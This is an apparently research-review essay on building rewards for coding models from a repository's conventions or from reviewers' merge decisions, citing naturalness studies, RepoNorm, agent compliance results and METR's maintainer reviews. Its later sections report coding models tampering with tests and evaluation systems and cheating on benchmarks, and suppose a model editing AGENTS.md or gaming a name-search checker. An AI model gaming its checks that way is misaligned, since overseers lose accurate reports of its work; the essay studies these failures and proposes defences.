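Every project has its own coding conventions, and maintainers often object to changes that break them. Most of the evidence is about what maintainers accept, so it is much less certain that following these conventions helps anyone understand the code.

### Whose convention?

The conventions of a language, an organisation, a project and a single file can conflict. *PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), a style guide for Python, ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide itself, and consistency within one module or function above both. If a project has its own guide, that guide takes precedence. Programmers may also break a rule to match surrounding code that already breaks it, although this can be a chance to clean up the old code instead.

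Some of PEP 8's rules have a reason that would apply in any project. For example, it suggests splitting a long sum before each plus or minus sign, so that the reader can see at the start of a line whether the program adds or subtracts the next amount. Other choices are arbitrary, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Python treats them the same, and PEP 8 only asks programmers to pick one and stick to it.

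*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) treats a convention as a pattern that everyone expects in a situation where other patterns would also have worked. That definition fits the quotation marks better than the sums. Driving on the left, for example, is no better than driving on the right, but everyone has to do the same. A general score can reward the rule about sums, but choosing the right quotation mark requires looking at the rest of the project.

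Google set its readability standard for the whole organisation. Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, written around 2019, describes a "readability" certificate that engineers earned separately for each programming language. They submitted changes to a central group of reviewers until they received few comments. The comments covered everything from idioms to documentation and tests. Every change to the company's main repository needed approval from someone with the certificate. About 20% of engineers were taking part at any time, as authors or reviewers.

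Google reasoned that uniform code lets readers concentrate on what the code does, without wondering why it looks unfamiliar. It also lets people change teams easily. The central reviewers were there partly to stop each team from developing its own style, so an engineer who copied a team's habits could still fail the review. Tens of thousands of engineers shared one repository, so that repository's standard covered most of a very large company. A repository-specific score would therefore mean something quite different at Google than in a project with three maintainers.

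### How predictable is a project's code?

Researchers can measure how distinctive a project is by training a simple language model on its code. Hindle and colleagues, in *On the Naturalness of Software*, did this for ten Java projects, using a model that counted how often each token followed the two before it. They trained it on 90% of a project's lines and calculated the average surprisal per token of the other 10%. This average, the cross-entropy, is lower when the code is more predictable.

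Code was more predictable than English. With longer sequences, the cross-entropy of English fell to just under 8 bits per word, while some of the Java projects fell below 2 bits per token. Java's strict grammar could explain that, so Hindle and colleagues also tested each project's model on the other nine projects. Average surprisal was always lower on the project's own code. Grammar can't explain this difference, because all ten projects use the same one.

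A project's code is distinctive partly because of its subject matter. When Hindle and colleagues grouped programs by purpose, such as mail or graphics, the cross-entropy was about 3 to 4.5 bits within a group and 5 to 5.5 bits between groups. Code for a mail program needs names for messages and recipients whatever style its programmers prefer, so a distinctive project doesn't necessarily have distinctive conventions.

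Code is also repetitive over very short distances. *A deep language model for software code* (2016) gives the example of a file in which `for (int size` appears more often than the usual `for (int i`. Tu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a cache, a second small model that counts only nearby code. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) gives the formula:

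p = λ · p(general) + (1 − λ) · p(cache)

Suppose a general model gives `sum_where` a probability of 1/1,024 after `total =`, which is 10 bits of surprisal. In the project's nearby code, `sum_where` comes next a quarter of the time. Weighting the two equally (λ = 0.5) gives a combined probability of about 0.125, which lowers the surprisal to about 3 bits. Including the project's code makes the name more predictable, much as it would be to a maintainer.

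Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, extended this idea to whole projects. In one test on Java code, the model could see every file in a project except the one it had to predict. Here are the average bits per token:

| How the model used the other files | Without a cache for the current file | With a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled with code from other projects | 5.30 | 3.32 |
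| Nearest directories given the most weight | 2.94 | 2.23 |

Without the cache, giving more weight to nearby directories saved 2.36 bits per token, making the correct token about five times as probable on average (2^2.36 ≈ 5.1). Other files in the same part of the project were almost as informative as the file itself.

Many of these savings come from names. A developer invents a variable or method name and uses it repeatedly in one part of the project but nowhere else. A model that has already processed the name will predict it easily, but that doesn't make the name a convention, let alone a good one.

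A study of Microsoft Office comes closer to separating a project's habits from its developers' habits. In *Products, Developers, and Milestones*, Saraiva, Bird and Zimmermann trained separate models on the code of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and another on the whole of Office. Each application's model did better on that application's code than the Office model did. For Word, cross-entropy was much lower with the Word model (11.84) than with the Office model (15.37). For PowerPoint, it was only slightly lower (14.75 compared with 15.33).

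They then studied five very active developers who had worked on all three applications. For each developer and application, they compared a model of the developer's changes to that application with a model of all the developer's changes to Office. The narrower model was better in all 15 comparisons. So the same developer writes somewhat different code in Word than in Excel, and a reviewer's own code from one project may be a poor guide to what that reviewer expects in another. But the applications also do different jobs, so some of the difference again comes from subject matter.

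### Learning the unwritten rules

Allamanis and colleagues used surprisal to find a project's unwritten conventions. For a name in a proposed change, their tool, Naturalize, collects other names that the project uses in similar places. It scores each candidate with a language model trained on the project's code, then suggests a replacement if one is clearly less surprising than the current name.

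In one code review, a Microsoft developer had named two inputs `res` and `str`. A colleague said these names didn't convey enough, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Naturalize is meant to catch such names before review.

The tool has two safeguards that a plain surprisal score lacks. First, it makes no suggestion when the project has no consistent convention. In the Microsoft code, for instance, some empty methods had a space between their braces and others didn't. Second, it tends to leave rare names alone in unusual contexts, because a rare name often marks code that does something unusual. A reward that simply favoured low surprisal could push a model to give that code a common but misleading name.

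Naturalize can also learn from a collection of popular projects instead of the current one. The scoring method stays the same, but the result is closer to a general score. With this kind of measure, choosing between f(code) and f(code, repository) largely means choosing which code to train on.

### Easier to understand or easier to accept?

Maintainers care about conventions. Allamanis and colleagues found feedback about them in roughly a third of the code reviews they examined, and suggestions about naming in almost a quarter. They also used Naturalize to write 18 patches for five open-source Java projects, and the maintainers accepted 14. Saraiva and colleagues cite work by Hellendoorn and colleagues, who used a language model to measure how well a contribution matched a project's style. A poor match could indicate that the maintainers would reject the contribution or ask for more work.

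None of this shows that the maintainers understood the conventional code better, since they may have been enforcing a rule for its own sake. People who don't know a project's style also tend to know less about how the project works, so their changes may have other problems. Some comments about convention are really general advice. For example, experiments on naming suggest that `queryResults` would be clearer than `res` to most readers in most projects.

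Google evaluated whether its certificate helped because hundreds of engineers were spending time on the reviews and some of their colleagues regarded the process as hazing. The teams responsible for C++ and Java agreed to abolish the process if the benefits were negligible. The evaluation, which Jaspan describes in *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, combined surveys with records of how long reviews took.

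Changes by certified engineers got through review faster, even after the researchers allowed for how long the engineers had worked at Google and for the extra round of review that uncertified authors usually need. Certified engineers were also more satisfied with the quality of their code, and most people who finished the process thought it was worthwhile.

Google kept the certificate, but we can't tell from the evaluation why the reviews were faster. Reviewers may have understood the code sooner or found less to complain about. The engineers may also have become better programmers in ways unrelated to consistency. The researchers found no numerical measure of code quality they trusted, so they asked engineers to rate their own code. They sent the survey about the process only to people who had completed it, which left out anyone who had given up.

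None of these studies directly tested whether a project's conventions make its code easier to understand. Soloway and Ehrlich found that experts lost much of their advantage when programs broke familiar rules, which makes such an effect plausible. But most programmers shared those rules, and the experiments didn't compare people who knew different projects.

A direct test would need maintainers from two projects, one that uses `sum_where` throughout and one that uses plain loops. Both groups would read both versions of the same code and predict its output. Here are some invented times in seconds:

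| Readers | Helper | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers who use `sum_where` | 4 | 9 |
| Maintainers who use loops, possible result 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Maintainers who use loops, possible result 2 | 7 | 8 |

In result 1, each group would be faster on its own project's version, so the ranking would reverse between groups. In result 2, the convention still matters, because the helper saves its regular users 5 seconds and the others only 1. But a general score could rank the helper first for everyone.

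The test should also count missed faults, because familiarity can make people careless. Suppose `sum_where` ignores negative amounts, and a change uses it to total a list that includes refunds. A maintainer who has often seen the name might approve the change without checking the helper, while a newcomer might open it and see the problem. Or the maintainer might be the only one to catch the fault, by remembering how the helper treats negatives. Measuring speed alone wouldn't show which happens more often.

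### AI tools and naming styles

Conventions also change, and have changed quickly since AI models began writing code. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 22,074 repositories linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case, which joins words with underscores as in `max_length`, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The AI models they tested also used snake_case more than human programmers did. However, some trends had started before AI tools became common, and C and C++ code showed fewer clear changes.

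In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) studied public GitHub repositories in six programming languages, created from 2015 to September 2025. For each repository, they calculated 27 features of its function, parameter and variable names, such as their average length and the share in snake_case. They then measured the distance between every pair of repositories written in the same language and created in the same quarter.

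Recent repositories were more alike than earlier ones in all six languages, though the timing of the change varied. In Python, the average distance fell by about 20%, from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025.

To look for a link with AI, Tamura and Tsugawa took repositories created in September 2025 and searched the messages that developers attach to their changes for the names of five AI tools, including Claude and Copilot. Repositories with a mention had longer names in every language. They also made more use of whichever style was already common in their language, which for Java is camelCase (as in `maxLength`):

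| Function names | AI tool mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Python, average length in characters | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| Python, share in snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Java, average length in characters | 14.5 | 11.8 |
| Java, share in camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |

So the AI-linked repositories followed each language's existing conventions more closely, rather than moving towards one style for all programming. The comparison is rough, because many developers use AI without mentioning it, and a message may name a tool for some other reason. The fall in diversity coincides with the spread of AI tools, but neither study shows that AI caused it.

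An experiment with one model shows how AI could make code more uniform. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 Java files five times in a row. The files already followed good practice, but only 45% of the lines stayed unchanged in the first round. In the next four rounds, 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% did. When the researchers started from copies with meaningless names or no comments, the results still moved towards similar code.

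GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have a preferred style that it applies to code from different starting points. The model saw each file without a surrounding project, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if it could see a repository's conventions. The experiment also doesn't show that the preferred style is clearer, since it mainly measured changes to the code.

### What local differences remain

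Tamura and Tsugawa built a network of almost 9 million GitHub users, linking two people if they had both contributed to the same repository. In five of the six languages, all except Rust, naming styles were most similar between repositories whose owners were directly linked, less similar when the owners were two steps apart, and less similar again at three steps. This held even for the most recent repositories, although repositories in general had become more alike.

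People may copy their collaborators' style, choose collaborators who already write as they do, or reuse the same code. The network also includes links that formed after some of the repositories were created. Whatever the cause, developers in different parts of the network are used to somewhat different names.

### Why agreement isn't clarity

If styles keep converging, a general score should work better, because readers will have more similar experience. That wouldn't show that the winning style is the clearest one. Suppose how easily reader r understands version v depends on two things:

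s(v, r) = q(v) + k · x(v, r)

Here q is how clear the version would be if the reader were equally used to every style, x is how familiar its style is to this reader, from 0 to 1, and k is how much familiarity helps. Let style A have a q of 5, style B have a q of 6, and k be 3:

| Readers | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Used to A | 8 | 6 |
| Used to B | 5 | 9 |

When there are both kinds of reader, the style that is clearer for one is less clear for the other. If AI tools write only style A until every reader is used to it, this reversal disappears, and a general score that ranks A first is right for every reader. Both ratings and tests of understanding would confirm that ranking. But those readers score 8, and they would have scored 9 if everyone had settled on B.

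A reward that favours the common style could also inflate that style's score. Models would write more of it, readers would get used to it, and language models would predict it better, so its score would improve even though q hadn't changed. To estimate q, researchers could teach each style to a separate group of beginners, give both groups the same amount of practice, and then compare how well they understand code in the style they learned.

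Some of the convergence may still be an improvement. Longer names often spell words out, and readers do better with full words than with single letters. The main reason to use more snake_case in Python is that other Python programmers use it.

Naming is also only a small part of what makes a project distinctive. Tamura and Tsugawa's features measure things such as the length of names and the placement of capitals and underscores. Two projects could match on all 27 features even if one uses `sum_where` to add up its orders and the other uses a loop every time.

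## Can a reward be built from one repository's conventions?

A reward can probably be built from one repository's conventions, at least those that a program or another AI model can check. Researchers have built systems that work out a project's conventions and systems that check code against them. Most of these systems guide an agent while it works, without changing the model. They cover many conventions that have little to do with readability, so a reward built from those conventions could teach a model to update the changelog without teaching it to write clearer code.

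### Passing the tests but breaking the rules

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract project rules from reviewers' comments. One rule from Django, the Python web framework, is that a certain function should catch only one type of error and let related errors through. After people checked the rules, 1,787 remained, covering 495 tasks in six projects. Three language models then voted on whether each agent's patch (its proposed change) followed the rules for its task.

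Yu and colleagues found that every agent broke at least one applicable rule in more than a third of its patches. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules, with an association of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward based only on tests therefore does little to train a model to follow a project's rules. The study left out simple style rules, so its results are more relevant to design than to readability.

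There is less evidence that maintainers reject agents' work for ignoring conventions. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar human ones. They rejected the other 92, one for bypassing the project's own way of converting data for storage and 59 without giving a reason. Code style was more often a reason for rework, with style fixes in 23.4% of the agent pull requests that needed revising.

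In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) also found no visible reason for a third of 353 rejections. Reviewers who stepped in before a merge often added missing tests or enforced the repository's conventions. Breaking a convention therefore seems to cause extra work more often than rejection, although it could have caused some of the unexplained rejections.

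### How RepoNorm finds a convention

RepoNorm, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, turns a repository into a written guide for coding agents. The guide lists norms, which include conventions and anything else that a change to the project should respect. Each norm has four parts:

n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the rule, s is the set of files it covers, c is the condition that triggers it, and e is any exception.

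To find written norms, RepoNorm scans the project's documentation, settings and automated workflows, and a language model extracts candidate norms. Suppose a contributor guide has an instruction to use pytest, a Python testing tool, for new tests. The candidate would include the rule (use pytest), the files it applies to (those in the `tests` folder) and the condition (someone is adding a test). A separate check compares each candidate with its source. A norm that required pytest for all existing tests would fail this check, because the instruction covers only new ones.

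Unwritten norms take more work. He and colleagues illustrate the process with Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Jinja has small functions called filters that transform a value, and many of them must handle an empty list.

1. RepoNorm notices that the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty.
2. It guesses a rule: every filter that reduces a list to a single value does this.
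3. It lists the functions in the file, and a language model checks them against the guess. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` fit. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally 0, and `join` returns an empty string.
4. It narrows the rule to filters that pick one element from the list. `sum` and `join` don't do that, so they no longer contradict it.

RepoNorm doesn't count `min` and `max` as two independent pieces of evidence, because they share a helper function. It then checks the narrowed rule again, using the project's history if the current code doesn't settle a question, and accepts the norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review. It saves accepted norms with their evidence in text files, organized by the part of the repository they cover.

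The Jinja norm is about what the code does, not how easy it is to read. But the same process could also detect that a project uses `sum_where` for its totals. RepoNorm might start with the rule that all totals use the helper, then narrow it to exclude a folder full of plain loops.

The accepted norms are mostly accurate but far from complete. GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of a sample of 300 (86%) to be correct in every detail. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms (22%) that He and colleagues had compiled separately for their tests. When an AI reviewer accepted more of the candidates, coverage rose to 53% but accuracy fell to 75%.

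### Do agents follow the guide?

He and colleagues measured this with the norm compliance rate, or NCR:

NCR = (1/T) · Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

For task i, Pᵢ is the number of applicable norms the patch met and Fᵢ is the number it broke. T is the number of tasks with at least one norm that the checks could decide. Every task counts equally, so an agent that meets six of eight norms on one task and neither of two on another has an NCR of (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375, even though it meets six of the ten norms overall.

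The test used 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, with an average of eight or nine of the 160 norms applying to each task. Agents worked with no guide, with general documentation written by a system called CodeWiki, or with RepoNorm's guide. Here are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Measure | No guide | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with contribution norms | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
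| Compliance with behavioural norms | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Tasks passing all tests | 59.5% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| Tasks passing all tests and all norms | 3.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% |

With RepoNorm's guide, compliance with contribution norms also rose from 32% to 43% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and from 25% to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three models are small and cheap, so stronger ones might need the guide less.

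Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes about changes, style and type annotations. In one Jinja task, Qwen's patch passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that the project requires. The NCR for contribution norms pools all six kinds, so agents could raise it a lot by updating changelogs and adding tests, without making their code easier to read. The behavioural norms cover things like compatibility and what a function returns.

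The last row of the table represents an increase from four tasks to ten. After He and colleagues corrected for making 12 such comparisons, that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.375, compared with 0.031 before the correction). The rates are low partly because there are so many norms to meet. If a patch had a 73% chance of meeting each norm, independently of the others, it would meet all eight or nine only about 7% of the time. A reward that required perfect compliance would be zero for nearly every attempt, so the model would have little to learn from.

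Many projects already give agents written guidance in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), these files document conventions, explain how to run the tests and suggest ways to find bugs. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes some agents that load the relevant file only when they open code in the same part of the repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally follow the instructions but don't complete significantly more tasks as a result. That isn't a reason to drop conventions from these files, because code can follow a convention without becoming more likely to pass a test.

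### Learning from past changes

A project's history can reveal conventions that nobody wrote down. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a description of a past change and the code from before it. The agent wrote its own version without seeing the real one, then compared the two and used a "skill document" to record what it had missed. It could add, revise or retire entries as it worked through more changes.

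Li and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on one internal repository, using 24 past changes for learning and seven later ones for testing. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between the files the agent edited and those the developers had edited rose from 61% to 80%. With the document, the agent's patches were on average 69% longer than the developers' own, down from 159% without it. This may mean that the agent reused existing helpers instead of writing new ones, as a project with `sum_where` would want, but the shorter patches could also just do less.

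Code style didn't improve. In the set-up for which Li and colleagues give details, two AI judges preferred the style of the agent with the skill document 27% of the time and that of the agent without it 38% of the time. In another set-up, the document didn't improve the choice of files. There were only seven test tasks, so any of these differences could easily change in a larger study.

### From a guide to a reward

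RepoNorm and the skill document both add text to the model's context without changing its weights, so if someone removes the text, the model behaves as it did before. Agents with RepoNorm's guide also used about a third more tokens than agents without one.

To train a model instead, developers could reuse the formula R = pass × (1 + λ · f) and let f be the share of applicable norms that a patch meets. Suppose a project has three norms for the order-total task: use `sum_where`, add a test and update the changelog. Three candidate patches pass the existing tests, and λ is 0.5:

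| Patch | Uses `sum_where` | Adds a test | Updates the changelog | f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| compact | no | yes | no | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| helper | yes | no | no | 0.33 | 1.17 |

The loop gets the highest reward, so training would push the model towards the version that the maintainers find least natural. This happens because the changelog and the test together count for more than the only norm that affects how the code reads. If f included only that norm, the helper version would get 1.5 and the other two would each get 1. Developers can still reward changelogs and tests, but they should use a separate term with its own weight.

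A reward like this could specialise a model in one repository, but training across many repositories would probably be more useful. If half the projects use a helper for totals and half use loops, a model that always writes the same one would average f = 0.5. A model that looks at the surrounding code first could score 1 in every project. Training would reward the habit of checking what a project does, which the model could apply to a repository it had never seen.

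The developers would need a check for each norm. The benchmark by He and colleagues includes automatic checks for its 160 norms, but RepoNorm itself only produces text. A language model could do the checking, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, where the combined verdicts of three models matched human judgements 80.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare agents on average, but training on such verdicts would also reinforce the errors in the other 19.2%.

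Developers should also decide which norms apply to a task before the model starts writing. The NCR excludes norms that don't apply, so if applicability depended on the finished patch, a model could raise its score by avoiding code with strict norms. For example, a patch that meets three of five applicable norms would score 0.6, but it would score 1 if it avoided triggering the two it breaks.

### Rewards that come close

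Masud and colleagues sort the rewards in their survey into five types: execution, test coverage, similarity to a reference, retrieval and preference. None of these is specifically about a project's conventions, but a similarity reward can include them indirectly. SWE-RL, one system in the survey, rewards similarity instead of running tests. If the reference is the change that maintainers merged, a patch scores higher when it uses the same helpers and names, but an equally good patch that solves the problem differently scores lower.

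The closest design to a repository-specific reward is a checklist. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had one model explore a repository and write a list of criteria for a task, each with a weight w from 1 to 3. Another model marked each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the patch's score was

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

They used the score to choose the best of 16 patches. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, the chosen one passed the hidden tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for a random choice. When the checklist's author couldn't look at the repository, the pass rate fell by 1.4 percentage points for these patches and by 4.0 points for a second model's. So information about the repository made the checklist better at finding correct code. Success was measured by passing the tests, so the results don't establish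 whether this information also helped find readable code.

A checklist cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents per patch to apply, which is cheap enough to consider for training. But for patches that passed the tests and scored below 0.7, GPT-5 judged 46% of the failed criteria to be of little use, often because they required one particular solution. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with these scores to future work.

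Other systems use information about the repository for different purposes. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives its reward model a checklist for each task, but it covers where to make the edit, what to preserve and how efficiently the agent works. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instructs the model that writes its criteria not to create separate criteria for formatting, comments or extracting helpers, unless a visible problem could affect the outcome. This stops harmless differences from affecting the score, but it also excludes most of what makes code readable.

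A model can also learn from one codebase without a reward. *SERA* (2026) generates examples from a repository and trains the model to imitate them, so it learns the project's patterns and conventions. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on two private company repositories. Imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the model copies whatever is in the examples, including habits the maintainers want to drop.

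### Bad, outdated and missing conventions

A reward based on a project's conventions also reinforces the bad ones. If every file uses names like `a1` and `a2`, a model trained to match the project will use them too. Developers could limit the damage by giving priority to a few general rules, such as penalties for the constructs that misled readers in both C and Java. Local conventions would then matter only when two versions are about equally clear to an outsider. Someone would still have to judge which local habits are harmful, because there is strong evidence against only a few constructs.

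Maintainers also break their own rules. Yu and colleagues found that some of the human patches that projects had accepted didn't follow the relevant design rules. When the evidence for a norm conflicts, it is safest to leave the norm out of f. RepoNorm does something similar when it sets a norm aside for review. Leaving norms out reduces coverage, and RepoNorm's accepted norms already miss most of what matters for the tasks.

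Written guidance also goes out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as configuration, and mentions a list of skills whose introduction gave three inconsistent counts. RepoNorm's guides can become stale too when the repository changes. Each training task needs norms from the version of the repository the model is working on, since it would be unfair to penalise a model for ignoring a rule the project adopted a year later. Later changes could also reveal the solution, so the Qwen Team removed them from its training repositories (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026).

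New projects have few conventions or none. A reward could start with a general score and rely more on the project as evidence builds up:

f = w · f(code, repository) + (1 − w) · f(code), where w = n / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of independent places in the code that support the local convention. With none, the general score alone determines f. With five, the local convention counts for a third of f, and with 40 it counts for 80%. The constant 10 is arbitrary, and developers would have to tune it. They should also exclude code the model wrote from the count, or its early choices could become the conventions it is later rewarded for following.

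### Satisfying the checker instead of the reader

He and colleagues tested their checks on 341 patches, each written to break a norm. The checks caught 302 and missed 39, all of which contained misleading documentation. These passed because the checks only tested whether the documentation had changed, not whether it was true. This hardly affects the main comparison between agents, because RepoNorm's advantage remained when the documentation checks were excluded.

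The same gap would matter much more in training. A reward that gives full marks for any change to the documentation doesn't train a model to make the change accurate, and a wrong explanation can be worse for a reviewer than none. The `sum_where` norm has a similar weakness. If the checker only searches for the name, a model could call the helper once, ignore the result and do the actual computation in a loop, which would make the code harder to read than if it used only the helper or only the loop.

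The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves, because the model gets better at finding differences between what the reward measures and what people want. An automated review of one Qwen model's attempts at coding tasks flagged tampering with the tests in 3.7% of attempts and with the evaluation system in 8.3%. With a repository-specific reward, a model could also edit the contribution guide or AGENTS.md to permit whatever it had written. Developers can prevent this by extracting the norms first and keeping them where the model can't change them.

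Some of the other problems can be fixed too. The Qwen Team filtered out flawed tasks and monitored how the model reached its solutions. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. For documentation, a checker could compare each new sentence with what the code does. But the check would rely on a language model's judgement, and the model in training might learn to write explanations that pass without being accurate.

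Better checks can show that code follows a convention, but not that the convention helps the project's readers. Before training, developers could test the project's maintainers on pairs of patches that differ in only one convention. Conventions that made the maintainers faster or more accurate would belong in f. Those that made no difference could be left to an automatic formatter or stay in the guide as house style.

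## Should a reward follow the judgement of particular reviewers?

Reviewers' judgements are probably more useful for checking a reward, or for telling a trained model what one person wants, than as a training target. A reward could score code highly when a particular reviewer approves of it, instead of using the repository's conventions as a proxy for the people who work on it. But approval depends on much more than clarity, and other people will read the code after the reviewer does.

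### Why follow reviewers at all?

Reviewers read code to decide whether to approve it, and a reviewer who approves a confusing change may have to fix it six months later. The students who rated Buse and Weimer's snippets would never have to maintain them. Reviewers also apply unwritten rules. RepoNorm missed most of the norms in its test, but someone who has maintained a project for years can often spot a breach without a list.

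Their decisions are also already recorded. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Every version had passed the automatic build checks. In 3,687 cases, they paired an early version of a change with the version the maintainers finally accepted. Xie and colleagues suggest using these pairs to train a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices and then supplies the reward.

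### Would maintainers merge code that passes its tests?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which tests decide whether a model's patch is correct. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues.

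The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which are now old. Without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check that this was fair, it also had the maintainers review some failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

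The maintainers could give three reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR found that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which the tests had missed.

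The mix of reasons varied between models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. But the quality category also covers problems other than readability, so the study can't show how many patches the maintainers rejected because they were hard to read.

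An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives a rough idea of what else goes wrong. METR's own staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none that a project could merge without more work. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read or maintain.

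### Correcting for noisy decisions

Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the standard for a good patch and divided every merge rate by it:

corrected merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

The average merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the average test score before the correction and 24.2 points below after it. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of the attempts, which the correction raises to 33%.

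With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error leaves out this uncertainty, but even a gap of about 16 points is substantial.

The maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches, and not all of those rejections were random mistakes. The reviewer may not have been the person who originally merged the patch, the project's standards may have changed since, and the maintainers had to work without the usual automatic checks. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. A reward based on that rating would lose less information than one based on a yes-or-no decision.

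When review decisions are noisy, a reward based on them often fails to favour the better patch. Suppose a reviewer would approve a good patch 68% of the time and a flawed one 40% of the time. If each patch gets one decision, the good patch earns the higher reward 41% of the time, the flawed one does 13% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Training can still work, but it needs many decisions for the random errors to average out.

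A reviewer's lasting quirks don't average out. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap could come from the project's standards or from one strict person. A reward would need to treat the two causes differently, since the project's standards would remain if that maintainer left. To tell them apart, METR would have needed several maintainers from each project to review the same patches.

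### What does a merge decision measure?

Reviewers decide whether to merge code based on its correctness, scope and clarity, as well as their own taste. A reviewer might reject a clear patch because it also edits an unrelated file, then merge a confusing one because it fixes an urgent bug. A reward based on those decisions would teach a model that the confusing patch was better.

Circumstances also matter in decisions on pull requests. In *Pull Request Decision Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects. Five factors accounted for about 83% of what their statistical model could explain. The most important was whether the submitter also made the final decision. Others included how long the pull request stayed open and whether the submitter was a core member of the project.

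None of the factors measured readability directly, so the study doesn't show how much readability matters. It did find that the submitter made the final decision in 43.6% of the pull requests. Those decisions are poor evidence that the code was clear to anybody else, so a reward should not be based on them.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which a submitter's social connection to the maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code afterwards.

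Reviewers of AI-written changes also consider the person behind the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who wanted a limited change, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence of testing, and somebody who would answer questions and maintain the code. Reviewers could therefore make different decisions about two identical patches if only one came with a person responsible for it.

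Maintainers can separate these considerations if someone asks them to. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write down what a patch needs before they would merge it. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet, and others only affect its score (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Readability is usually in the second group. If maintainers will merge code they find somewhat hard to read, a reward that depends only on merging gives that code the maximum reward.

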